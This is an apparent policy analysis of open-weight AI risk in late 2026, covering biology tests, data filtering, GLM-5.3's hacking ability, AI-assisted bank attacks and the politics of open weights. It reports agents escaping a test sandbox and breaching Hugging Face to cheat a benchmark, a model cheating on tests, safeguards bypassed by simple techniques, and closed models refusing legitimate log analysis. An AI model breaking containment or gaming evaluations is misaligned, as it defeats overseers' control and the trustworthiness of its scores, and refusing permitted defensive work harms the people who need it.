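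The modified model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of biological danger. It might have slightly increased biological capability compared with other open-weight models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two, on most of the biology tests. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

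This is a better method than testing the model as shipped, and OpenAI's engineers were probably more skilled than most attackers. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and it measured the model's performance on tests, not whether people could use it to do dangerous work. The study also covers only the training methods and tools available in 2025. If someone later finds a better way to improve gpt-oss, OpenAI cannot withdraw the model, even if it revises its estimate.

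### Open-weight models in late 2026

Reflection ran four of SecureBio's knowledge tests on Beam and twelve other open-weight models. SecureBio wrote the tests, but Reflection had an interest in showing that Beam was not unusual.

| Test subject | Best open-weight model | Score | Expert reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | Beam | 61% | 31% |
| Practical virology (text questions only) | GLM-5.2 | 56.4% | 21.1% |
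| Molecular biology | Kimi K3 | 59.3% | 33% |
| Advanced biology problems | Kimi K3 | 47.9% | 14% |

On the pathogen test, all thirteen models beat the expert reference score, even though the experts answered questions chosen to suit their fields. The closed models are not far ahead. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's new model scored about 61 per cent on the virology test, compared with 56.4 per cent for GLM-5.2. The comparison is rough because Reflection left out questions with images and SecureBio left out questions the model refused to answer.

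The models differ much more in what they refuse. SecureBio's BioTIER test has 398 requests that a model should refuse when they come from the general public and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. SecureBio tested 52 open and closed models and found that the most cautious refused almost all the dangerous requests, but the best open-weight model refused fewer than half.

Reflection's later run gave higher refusal rates for three open-weight models: 77.1 per cent for Muse Glimmer, 64.6 per cent for Beam and 61.3 per cent for gpt-oss-120b. Since gpt-oss-120b dates from 2025, either SecureBio had not included it or the two organisations measured refusals differently. The other ten models, including K3, had refusal rates of at most 35.9 per cent. BioTIER counts an answer as a failure to refuse even if it is wrong, so these rates measure how willing a model is to help, not how useful its help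 would be.

### How far the older results carry over

The trial's participants used closed models from mid-2025. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, so the best of them in late 2026 are probably at least as capable as the models in the trial. They have also improved at a type of work that caused problems in the trial. In a simulated DNA-design task that Reflection ran, eleven of the thirteen open-weight models solved all ten problems at least once in three attempts. The task differed from the one in the laboratory, and nobody assembled the DNA.

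The upper limit of 2.6 therefore does not apply to current models. Hong and colleagues themselves warned that their results might not suit a worst-case estimate. Their broader finding, that high test scores can greatly overstate what a novice achieves in the lab, is more likely to last. Better models may explain techniques more clearly and make fewer mistakes, but they do not give people the manual skill to carry out those techniques.

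OpenAI's reassurance about gpt-oss became outdated sooner, because it relied on a comparison with o3. According to *BioTIER* (2026), the paper that describes SecureBio's test, by mid-2026 OpenAI was treating GPT-5.5 as "High" for biological and chemical risk, and Anthropic had added protections to Claude Opus 4.8 because it judged that the model could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known biological weapons. If open-weight models follow a few months behind, some may already have reached the level at which these companies thought extra protection was needed. The companies set those levels as a precaution, so reaching one does not show that a model can get a novice through the whole process.

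A trial with 153 beginners also cannot show how much AI would help organised groups or state programmes. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that organised groups can pool skills and equipment, and so turn information into practical ability more easily than a lone actor can. State programmes may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but even a small improvement could matter more in their hands.

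### Filtering the training data

A model that refuses dangerous requests still has the underlying knowledge. In Reflection's own results, Beam refused more dangerous requests than all but one of its rivals, but it also scored highest on human pathogens. Someone who trained away its refusals would have a model that knows a lot about human pathogens.

Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of their training data, then trained language models on the rest from scratch. These models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material much better than models with conventional safeguards did, and the filtering did not measurably harm their other abilities. This makes filtering the most promising safeguard that can survive a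 release, though the models were small by the standards of 2026.

The main weakness of filtering is that a model can use information that was not in its training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that O'Brien's filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. Many current models can search the web, and nobody can stop the owner of a private copy from connecting it to a library of papers. Filtering may still help, because a model without training in a subject may be worse at finding and combining the right documents, as human beginners are. The paper says researchers had not tested this directly in large models.

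Filtering also seems less reliable for specialised biology models, which learn from genetic sequences and similar data. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that further training, or probing a model's internal workings, can bypass filtering. Some of the filtered knowledge is also useful for vaccines and medicine, so developers have to decide how much legitimate research to give up. Filtering the training data for new models also doesn't change models that are already public.

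Moonshot has used the method commercially, though to limit hacking ability. It said it had removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping the model's general coding skills, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). So a company under commercial pressure was willing to give up some capability, and could do the same for biology.

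*ABC-Bench* (2026), which describes SecureBio's tests of multi-step biological work, recommends stronger screening of DNA orders, a defence that would apply whichever model a person used. It also suggests keeping the riskiest abilities out of widely available models and offering them to researchers whose identity has been verified. Screening needs to improve. In a simulated test of whether models could get dangerous sequences past screening, K3 averaged 46.2 per cent, the highest score among the thirteen open-weight models. The test covered only ten sequences and involved no real orders.

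### Permanent release, and the risks of closed models

The strongest general argument for caution is that a developer can publish withheld weights later if they prove safe, but cannot undo a release. Researchers and businesses go without the model in the meantime, but that loss is mostly temporary. The argument is weaker if waiting would never produce better evidence, because caution could then justify keeping every model closed for ever.

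Defenders of open weights reply that closed models are not safe either, because thieves can steal the weights and people given restricted access can leak them. Meta tried to limit its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, but copies soon spread online. Publishing stolen weights is as permanent as releasing them deliberately. But a deliberate release is certain to give everyone the weights, while theft may never happen, and a government that stole a model would have good reason to keep it to itself.

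Misuse of closed models is better documented than misuse of open ones. The scientists Anthropic blocked were using a closed model, and clever prompts sometimes defeat safeguards. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its classifiers switched off, the model refused only 2.1 per cent of requests to help evade DNA screening. Kapoor and colleagues rightly warned against assuming that closed release is safe.

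These cases also show how a closed developer can respond to a problem. Anthropic found the scientists and cut off their access, though nobody knows how many others it missed. Before GPT-6.2 Astra's public launch, OpenAI responded to SecureBio's report of the weakness by supplying a version that refused every such request. The reply therefore shows that closed models carry some of the same risk, but it doesn't show that they carry as much.

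A more serious problem for the case against release is that similar models are already public. SecureBio argues that even the best safeguards give little practical security if people can download a capable, permissive alternative. If so, withholding another model of the same ability would achieve little. The irreversibility argument is strongest for the first open-weight model that makes a dangerous task feasible for many more people, but current tests cannot reliably identify that model in advance.

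## Cyberattack and cyberdefence with open-weight models

Hackers have apparently already used AI models against real banks, so the case for restricting open weights relies less on prediction in cybersecurity than in biology. But restriction is also hardest to justify there, because defenders need almost the same skills as attackers.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker can take advantage of. Suppose a program sets aside memory for a 64-character name but never checks its length. A longer name spills into the neighbouring memory, an error called a buffer overflow. A defender who notices the mistake adds a length check and sends users the corrected program, known as a patch. An attacker who notices it writes an exploit, an input that spills over so that the computer runs the attacker's instructions.

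Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* warns against confusing finding vulnerabilities with developing exploits. Finding vulnerabilities is equally useful to attackers and defenders. Exploits are more useful to attackers, though defenders also build them to prove that a flaw is real and to decide what to fix first. A developer therefore cannot easily train a model to help only defenders, since a request to find memory errors in code looks the same whoever sends it.

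For a while, the leading models were much better at finding software flaws than at exploiting them, which helped defenders. Anthropic said this of Claude Opus 4.6 a month before it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It then had Mythos Preview repeat an earlier experiment in which Opus 4.6 had tried to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, and in 29 more cases gained control of the processor's registers, a step towards running code of its choice. The next version of Firefox fixed all the flaws, so these exploits would have threatened only people who had not updated.

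### GLM-5.3

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. About five months later, people could download an open-weight model with similar skills.

The model was GLM-5.3, from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

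Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The training still applies when someone runs a private copy, but the screening and monitoring do not. The licence allows almost any use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the model's size as 320 billion parameters, about a ninth of Kimi K3's, so it needs far less hardware.

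Z.ai published its own comparison with Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. The figures come from KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* and eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

| Test | Skill | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding and verifying flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Building working exploits | 54.4% | 78.0% |
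| ExploitGym, six hours | Attack tasks completed | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at the skill that attackers and defenders both need, but was well behind at the one that mainly helps attackers. Giving it six hours instead of two raised the number of ExploitGym tasks it completed only from 105 to 130. This is mildly reassuring, but the gap may not last. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent when CAISI ran ExploitBench on it in July, beating the previous leader among open-weight models.

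CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released. That ranking covered only open-weight models, but Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with the best closed ones twelve days later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance.

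Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments see an open competitor as dangerous. But Epoch AI also rated GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of March and April on its own index. The comparison with Mythos Preview is probably about right, though it doesn't mean that GLM-5.3 equals the best closed models of autumn 2026.

In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The two-week delay had produced little protection.

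Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as the model before it, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The testing company Irregular saw it succeed at multi-stage attacks. In separate tests, it broke its instructions and cheated to get correct answers, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that cheats can get a good score for a skill it lacks, so testers have to check how it reached its answers. Defenders also have reason to be careful about giving such a model access to their company's network.

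The speed of the change matters more than any one score. Z.ai released the previous model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged its cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which almost never managed to exploit the Firefox flaws. UK AISI reached the same view on its narrower tasks. On these comparisons, open-weight models went from rarely building exploits to doing so about as well as Mythos Preview in under three months.

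### The attacks of autumn 2026

South Korea's banks began reporting break-ins on 30 September. Within a week, attackers had hit at least seven financial institutions and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). At Shinhan Bank, the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers leaked. The attacks also affected 119 customers at KB Kookmin Bank and 89 at Hana Bank.

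Investigators reportedly found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese-language tool for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points). ARTEX automates work that normally requires an expert, such as scanning for vulnerabilities and planning a route through a network. Such a tool needs a language model to make decisions, and public reports cited by the US House Homeland Security Committee identify the model as one of DeepSeek's.

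The evidence that AI carried out the attacks is good but circumstantial. President Lee Jae Myung said only that "signs have emerged" of AI agents in at least some of them. Lim Jong-in, a security professor at Korea University, pointed to their speed, telling Lee (2026), in *[EXPLAINER] How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* that human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale. He also warned against blaming China on the basis of a Chinese tool, which anyone could have used. The attackers used internet addresses in at least twelve countries, and a week after the first reports nobody knew who the attackers were.

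The direct damage was limited. A 2025 breach at the retailer Coupang affected 33 million people, nearly 500 times as many as these breaches did. Hwang Suk-jin of Dongguk University said the attackers had got into supporting networks, which banks protect less well than their core systems, though he thought they might have been testing for a larger attack. The indirect damage may have been greater. *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026) reports that demand deposits at the five largest banks fell about 3 per cent, from 675.5 trillion won on 30 September to 655.4 trillion on 11 October. The breaches may explain only part of the fall, since customers move money for many reasons.

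If the reports about DeepSeek are right, the Korean attacks used a model that was less capable at hacking than GLM-5.3, so they are not proof of what GLM-5.3 will do. Keeping GLM-5.3 closed would not have stopped the attacks, but better protection of the supporting networks might have. The reports also do not establish that open weights were essential. If the attackers reached the model through DeepSeek's own paid service, they were using it in the same way as a closed model.

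Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks used no new methods but were faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

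This is the best evidence that criminals use open-weight models. It also weakens the claim that restricting open weights would stop them, since some could presumably switch to resold access to closed models. That access would be less dependable, because a closed developer can find and cancel a resold account. On the marginal-risk test, open weights seem to have made ordinary attacks cheaper and harder to interrupt, but there is little evidence so far that they have made new kinds of attack possible.

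According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the model's weights. Lambert thinks this weakens the argument for banning open models. It is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and an attacker who runs a private copy leaves no record with Z.ai. Investigators may find the tool an attacker used without learning which model was behind it.

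### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-known use of an open-weight model for defence was against an attack by AI agents in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The models broke out, exploited a zero-day vulnerability (one unknown to the software's makers) and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* says they were trying to cheat on a benchmark. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the evaluation was scored.

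Hugging Face then had to work out from the attack logs what the agents had done. Reading such logs is slow work that language models do well, but the commercial closed models refused to do it on security grounds. Attack logs contain many attack commands, so a safeguard that looks for malicious content is likely to flag them. Hugging Face instead used open-weight models that it could run itself, including a Chinese one, according to Greenberg in *Tech CEOs Defend Open-Weight AI Models to Lawmakers*.

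Supporters of open weights have emphasized this story, and they are right that it shows a real drawback of safeguards, since the closed models failed a legitimate defender during an emergency. The company could not change the closed models' rules, but it could run an open-weight model immediately without asking anyone. Because it ran the model on its own machines, it also did not have to send sensitive logs to an outside company. Nvidia, which profits when more companies run their own models, argues that defenders need this freedom most when speed matters.

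The case does not show that defenders need the most dangerous open-weight models. Hugging Face needed help reading logs, which is much easier than building exploits, and it got that help a month before GLM-5.3 existed. If a policy had kept only the models best at building exploits closed, Hugging Face would still have had models it could use.

The incident also does not show that closed models must fail defenders, because the refusals came from rules that the developers had chosen. OpenAI or Anthropic could have verified Hugging Face's identity and switched off the relevant restrictions. Hugging Face was also an unusual victim. Its business is open models, so it had the staff and equipment to set one up quickly. A hospital with the same logs and refusals might not have had the staff or equipment to do so.

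The attack suggests that keeping weights closed is not enough, because OpenAI had not published the weights of the models that broke in, and its control over them did not prevent the attack. OpenAI could still stop the models afterwards, which Z.ai could not do with a copy of GLM-5.3 that someone else was running.

### Trusted access for defenders

Developers of closed models can avoid some of these refusals through trusted access, in which they check an organisation's identity and purpose before letting it use abilities that the public version blocks. They can withdraw access if the organisation misuses those abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting flaws.

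Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for Mythos Preview, is the largest public test of giving defenders a head start. Fasano and colleagues report that its members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. The count comes from Anthropic and does not show how many of the flaws have been fixed. Still, attackers could have found many of the same flaws with a similar model, so the head start was probably valuable.

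Z.ai has borrowed the approach. It gave vetted security partners early access to GLM-5.3's most sensitive features and published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. This work was useful, but it is not an argument for releasing the weights, because a developer can use its own model to find and report flaws in public software whether or not it publishes the model.

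The main objection to trusted access is that it leaves people out. Z.ai says that defensive tools should reach open-source developers and small security teams, not only large organisations. This is self-interested but reasonable. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may not look like a trusted partner to an American company, and a security team in a country where that company does no business may have no way to apply. Vetting also takes time, which an organisation under attack does not have, so Hugging Face would have needed its approval before July.

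Developers could address some of these problems by approving hospitals, banks and software maintainers in advance, and by offering a separate service for analysing logs, which would help an attacker much less than one that builds exploits. But the developer would still decide who counts as a defender. Defenders who find that unacceptable, or who cannot send their data to an outside service, have a good reason to prefer open weights.

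### What decides the balance

Because both sides can use the same skill, the outcome depends largely on who gets it first and what they do with the time. A flaw stops threatening an organisation only after someone has found it, someone has written a patch and the organisation has installed the patch. Defenders with early access to a closed model can finish before an equally capable open-weight model arrives if

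time to find + time to fix + time to install < the open model's lag.

Suppose open-weight models lag closed ones by six months, in line with UK AISI's and Epoch AI's estimates for cyber skills. Defenders find a flaw two months after a closed model appears, and the patch is ready a month later. A company that installs updates within a month is safe by the end of month four, two months before an open-weight model can exploit the flaw. A factory that updates its machines once a year could remain exposed until month fifteen, nine months after anyone can download such a model.

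AI mostly shortens the time needed to find flaws. Glasswing's members found thousands, and Z.ai's ledger lists an average of about nine per project. Somebody then has to check each report, write a patch that doesn't break anything else and persuade users to install it. Models can help write patches, but they cannot make a factory stop its machines for an update. A patch also helps attackers locate the flaw, because they can compare the old version of the program with the new one. The organisations slowest to update may therefore be in more danger after a patch comes out than before.

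The lag helps outside defenders only if they can use the closed model while it lasts. UK AISI likewise describes the lag as a chance for defenders with access to the best closed systems to act before similar capabilities are available without the same safeguards. Delaying an open release can extend this period, but Z.ai's two-week delay would add only about 8 per cent to a six-month lag.

Organisations also differ in how much they gain from an open-weight model. A large bank with trusted access to a better closed model gains little from the release of GLM-5.3, while its attackers gain a lot. A small company without such access gains a tool but may have nobody who can use it. South Korea's banks responded to the attacks by hiring specialists and buying AI systems that probe for weaknesses and respond to intrusions. A town council or a small clinic probably cannot afford to do the same. Such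 organisations rely mainly on the companies and volunteers who write their software, so the defensive value of open weights depends largely on whether those developers can get an equally good model some other way.

Defenders have one lasting advantage with new software, because its developers can search it for flaws before anyone else sees it. If they routinely use models as good as the attackers', they can fix many flaws before the software reaches users. But when a manufacturer has stopped issuing patches for old equipment, no head start gives defenders enough time to fix it, and the owner can only disconnect the machine or replace it.

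## Who defends open weights, and why

Technology companies cited cyberdefence, among other arguments, when they asked Washington not to restrict open-weight models in a public letter dated 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 eight days earlier. On 20 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, news broke that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models.

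### The July letter

The signatories want AI to develop the way open-source software did. Anyone can read, change and reuse open-source code, which now supports most of the internet and many federal agencies. They think American leadership depends less on having the best model than on getting AI into factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms.

Defenders of open weights argue that they would let a business or university build on an advanced model without paying to train one. It could use cheap, specialised models for routine work and save expensive ones for hard problems. Competition among developers, cloud companies and chip makers would lower prices. Customers who ran their own models would also keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier.

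The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of the weights after release and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that closed models can be breached or misused too, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

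This reply covers only part of what they concede. It works best for cyberattacks, where attackers and defenders use similar skills. The letter does not mention biological weapons. Screening DNA orders probably protects people from those weapons better than giving defenders the same model attackers have.

The comparison with open-source software also has a weakness. People who run a program usually want the corrected version when a volunteer finds a flaw, because the flaw endangers them. Someone who uses an open-weight model to attack others has no reason to switch to a version with better safeguards, so public inspection can reveal a model's weaknesses without making the copies already in use any safer.

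The signatories ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also ask it not to confuse distillation, which they call a widely used technique, with unlawful copying from closed models.

These defenders want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", but they do not say when a restriction would stop being premature, or whether any model would be too dangerous to publish. Waiting for proof of harm is risky because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

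### From 25 signatories to more than 270

The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and Mozilla. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were absent, and Tom's Hardware noted that none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. A day later, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 signatories, including OpenAI. Axios reported that Google joined the same weekend.

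The list of signatories had grown to 235 by 2 August, when Willison, in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), described the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban on safety grounds. By the next day, the updated letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 signatories, including Amazon but not Anthropic.

Masnick (2026) says in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google reconsidered because coverage had come to focus on their absence. This is plausible given how quickly they signed. Signing also required little of them, since the letter does not commit anyone to publishing a model. OpenAI mostly sells closed models, but it had already released its gpt-oss models in 2025, so signing was consistent with its record.

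Later signatories broadened the group. Most of the original 25 sold AI products, computing or software, or invested in companies that did. By August the list included Comcast, DoorDash, Spotify and Uber, which are mainly customers for AI. Despite the letter's title, some signatories are foreign, including Mistral from France, SAP and Siemens from Germany, and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo.

The count still overstates how many signatories reached their view independently. The American Innovators Network, which lobbies for start-ups, launched in partnership with the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and all three were among the first 25 signatories. Mistral and Black Forest Labs were also in that group. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Nemotron coalition brings eight AI labs together* reports that both had joined an Nvidia project in March to build open models on Nvidia's cloud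 service.

### What the supporters gain

Axios observed that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. Nvidia is the clearest case. It sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it benefits from every additional model people want to run. Dell sells the servers, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power. Amazon's interests are more mixed, since it has also invested heavily in Anthropic.

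Companies that build products on other people's models want low prices. According to Greenberg, leaders at Palantir and Microsoft have argued that open weights help limit AI costs because firms can run the models in their own data centres. American developers of open-weight models, such as Reflection, want to stay free to publish them, but they would also gain if the government banned their Chinese competitors.

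The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz publicly defends open models on grounds of national power. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue that the models developers build on will become the infrastructure of the world's AI systems. They expect developers to choose open-source tools because these are cheap and easy to modify. Both claims can be true, but the firm would have reason to support open models even if China had none, because venture investors benefit when the start-ups they fund can spend less on AI.

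Open-source foundations have less to sell. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation exist partly to promote software that anyone can inspect and change, and both signed at the start. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) presents open models as a continuation of three decades of open-source work. The foundation is not entirely independent of the industry, however, because technology companies pay much of its budget.

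Academics need access to weights for more specific reasons. A researcher who wants to know how a model stores dangerous knowledge, or whether further training can remove its refusals, has to examine or change the weights. Experiments on a closed service are also hard to repeat, because the developer can alter the model at any time. The letter mentions universities and includes a request for computing power for researchers, but no university is on the August list.

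Published weights do not give researchers everything they want. Hugging Face told the White House in a 2025 submission that fully transparent models, with accessible training data and procedures, could support "the most extensive safety certifications", according to VentureBeat. Few of the models that the letter defends are that transparent.

Some support comes from people who favour free markets. *America's Biggest Tech Companies Just Asked Washington, DC* (Bolt, 2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, presented the letter as a request for a free and competitive AI market. This reading is selective, because the signatories also want public help with computing power and training data. The August list includes 1789 Capital, an investment firm that Donald Trump Jr. joined in 2024.

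The supporters also had an ally in the White House. David Sacks, a venture investor who advised President Trump on AI, had publicly championed open weights, according to Axios. Meanwhile, other officials were accusing Chinese companies of copying American models, so his support did not settle the administration's policy.

### Civil-liberties groups

The American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology opposed the encryption controls of the 1990s. None of them is on the August list. Almost all the signatories are companies, so the groups' absence does not show that they support limits on open weights or that they have taken no position.

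The letter also omits the arguments these groups made about encryption. It never uses the words "freedom", "speech" or "privacy". The signatories write about competition, national leadership and "sovereignty", by which they mostly mean an organisation's control over its own technology. A civil-liberties group could agree with all of this and still see little reason to sign.

Masnick, who writes about technology and free speech, and the privacy company Proton have similar concerns. Masnick compared the case for banning Chinese models to the earlier case against TikTok, and Proton joined a separate appeal by start-ups.

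### American models and Chinese models

Some defenders of open weights want American companies to remain free to publish their models, while others want Americans to keep access to Chinese models. A person can support the first goal and oppose the second.

In a document his office published on 29 July, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, proposed keeping government contractors from using Chinese models while encouraging American open ones. He wanted foreign customers to build on American models so that the United States could set standards and create "dependencies". A bill in Congress took a similar approach in September. It would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

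The July letter does not mention China, Moonshot or DeepSeek. Its request to avoid premature restrictions on open models could cover Chinese models, but someone who wanted to protect only American ones could also sign it. This vagueness probably helped the letter attract signatures, but it also led to confusion. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) asked whether the companies' support was genuine, although the letter never states the position in that headline.

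Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was more direct and called Chinese open models "excellent". Fortune (2026) noted that this overlapped awkwardly with Beijing's own message in favour of openness. China's state news agency, Xinhua, also published a long, sympathetic summary of the letter. The overlap is embarrassing for a campaign about American leadership, but policymakers cannot infer from it whether American firms benefit from using the models.

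### The start-ups' appeal

The clearest defence of access to Chinese models came two days before the July letter, when nearly 200 start-ups and other firms wrote to the administration through the new Little Tech Association. They asked for targeted safeguards and warned that a broad ban would kill hundreds of companies and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026), in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*. Constantin describes the signatories as American start-ups, but they include Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and Proton, which is Swiss.

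Sina's *近200家美国公司跪求特朗普* (2026) includes a Chinese translation of the appeal. The association cites a survey of Y Combinator founders in which nearly half the companies that responded ran most of their production work on open-weight models. Most of them used American hosting companies or their own hardware, so using a Chinese model usually did not require sending data to China.

Cotton cites a higher figure from a report that nearly 80 per cent of American start-ups build applications on Chinese models. The two figures are hard to compare because a company might use a Chinese model for one minor feature and do most of its work with a closed American one. The survey is a better guide to dependence, though Y Combinator founders are not typical of all start-up founders, and those with strong views may have been more likely to respond.

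The start-ups accept more regulation than their warnings suggest:

- **Publication.** American developers should be free to publish weights unless the government can show that doing so creates a substantially greater risk than offering similar access through a hosted service, and that narrower safeguards would not work. Any lasting threshold should have a clear basis in law and a time limit.
- **Hosting.** Companies that rent out very large models could verify customers, keep logs and limit heavy use.
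- **Sensitive uses.** Agencies could set stricter rules for models under a foreign adversary's control when they are part of government, national security or critical infrastructure systems. Ordinary businesses that run a Chinese model in the United States should not face those rules unless the foreign developer keeps some control or can reach their data.
- **Theft.** The government should act against stolen models, fraudulent accounts and large-scale extraction from closed models.
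- **Review.** Officials should state each rule's aim, how they will measure its success and when they will review it. They should also check whether foreigners can get the same models elsewhere.

These proposals are more useful than the July letter because officials could turn them into rules. The test for publication is a version of marginal risk that compares the danger of releasing the weights with that of a hosted model. But the government would have to prove the danger before release, and with current evaluation methods it would probably fail in most cases, including some where the danger was real.

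The hosting proposal suits a model as large as K3, which most users have to rent from a hosting company. It works less well for smaller models, which more people can run without one. Z.ai announced one such model, GLM-5.3, three weeks after the appeal.

The prediction that hundreds of companies would fail is also uncertain. Start-ups that lost access to Chinese models could use American open-weight ones or pay for closed ones. By Sebastian Raschka's estimates from early December, a start-up switching from the best Chinese open-weight model to the best American one would have lost about 84 days of progress, and it might also have had to pay more. The loss would probably have been larger in July, before Amazon released Ergo, the American model in that comparison.

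### Regulation in general

Opposing limits on open weights is also different from opposing AI regulation, as the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for business software companies, shows. In early December 2026, it urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that the benefits, including lower AI costs, reach many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

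The same group had asked the Senate Commerce Committee in July for a federal AI law, calling for targeted transparency requirements, standards for labelling the origin of content, and narrow safeguards for frontier models that threaten national security (BSA, 2026). It wants both access to open weights and some regulation of the most capable models. These aims would conflict if an open-weight model became capable enough to need the safeguards, because some safeguards work only while the developer controls the model.

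Andreessen Horowitz also supports some federal rules. VentureBeat reported in 2025 that the firm wanted the federal government to take the lead, so that companies would not face a different law in every state, and to regulate specific harms rather than model development. In the same round of submissions, OpenAI and Google put more emphasis on reducing government oversight. So the strongest supporters of open weights in 2026 were not always the companies that had pushed hardest for deregulation a year earlier.

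### The Open Secure AI Alliance

On 27 July Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members share tools for protecting software and AI agents. StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* noted the absence of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The list in Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* has since grown to about 120 partners, including Visa, Samsung and Capital One. It still omits those three developers and Meta, although Meta was one of the letter's first signatories.

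The alliance's main example is the break-in at Hugging Face, where closed models refused to help analyse the attack. Nvidia says policymakers should treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", and it opposes blanket restrictions on the most capable ones. It admits that people can misuse open models or weaken their safeguards, and says the world needs both open and closed models. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company that signed the letter and joined the alliance, also wants defenders to have both.

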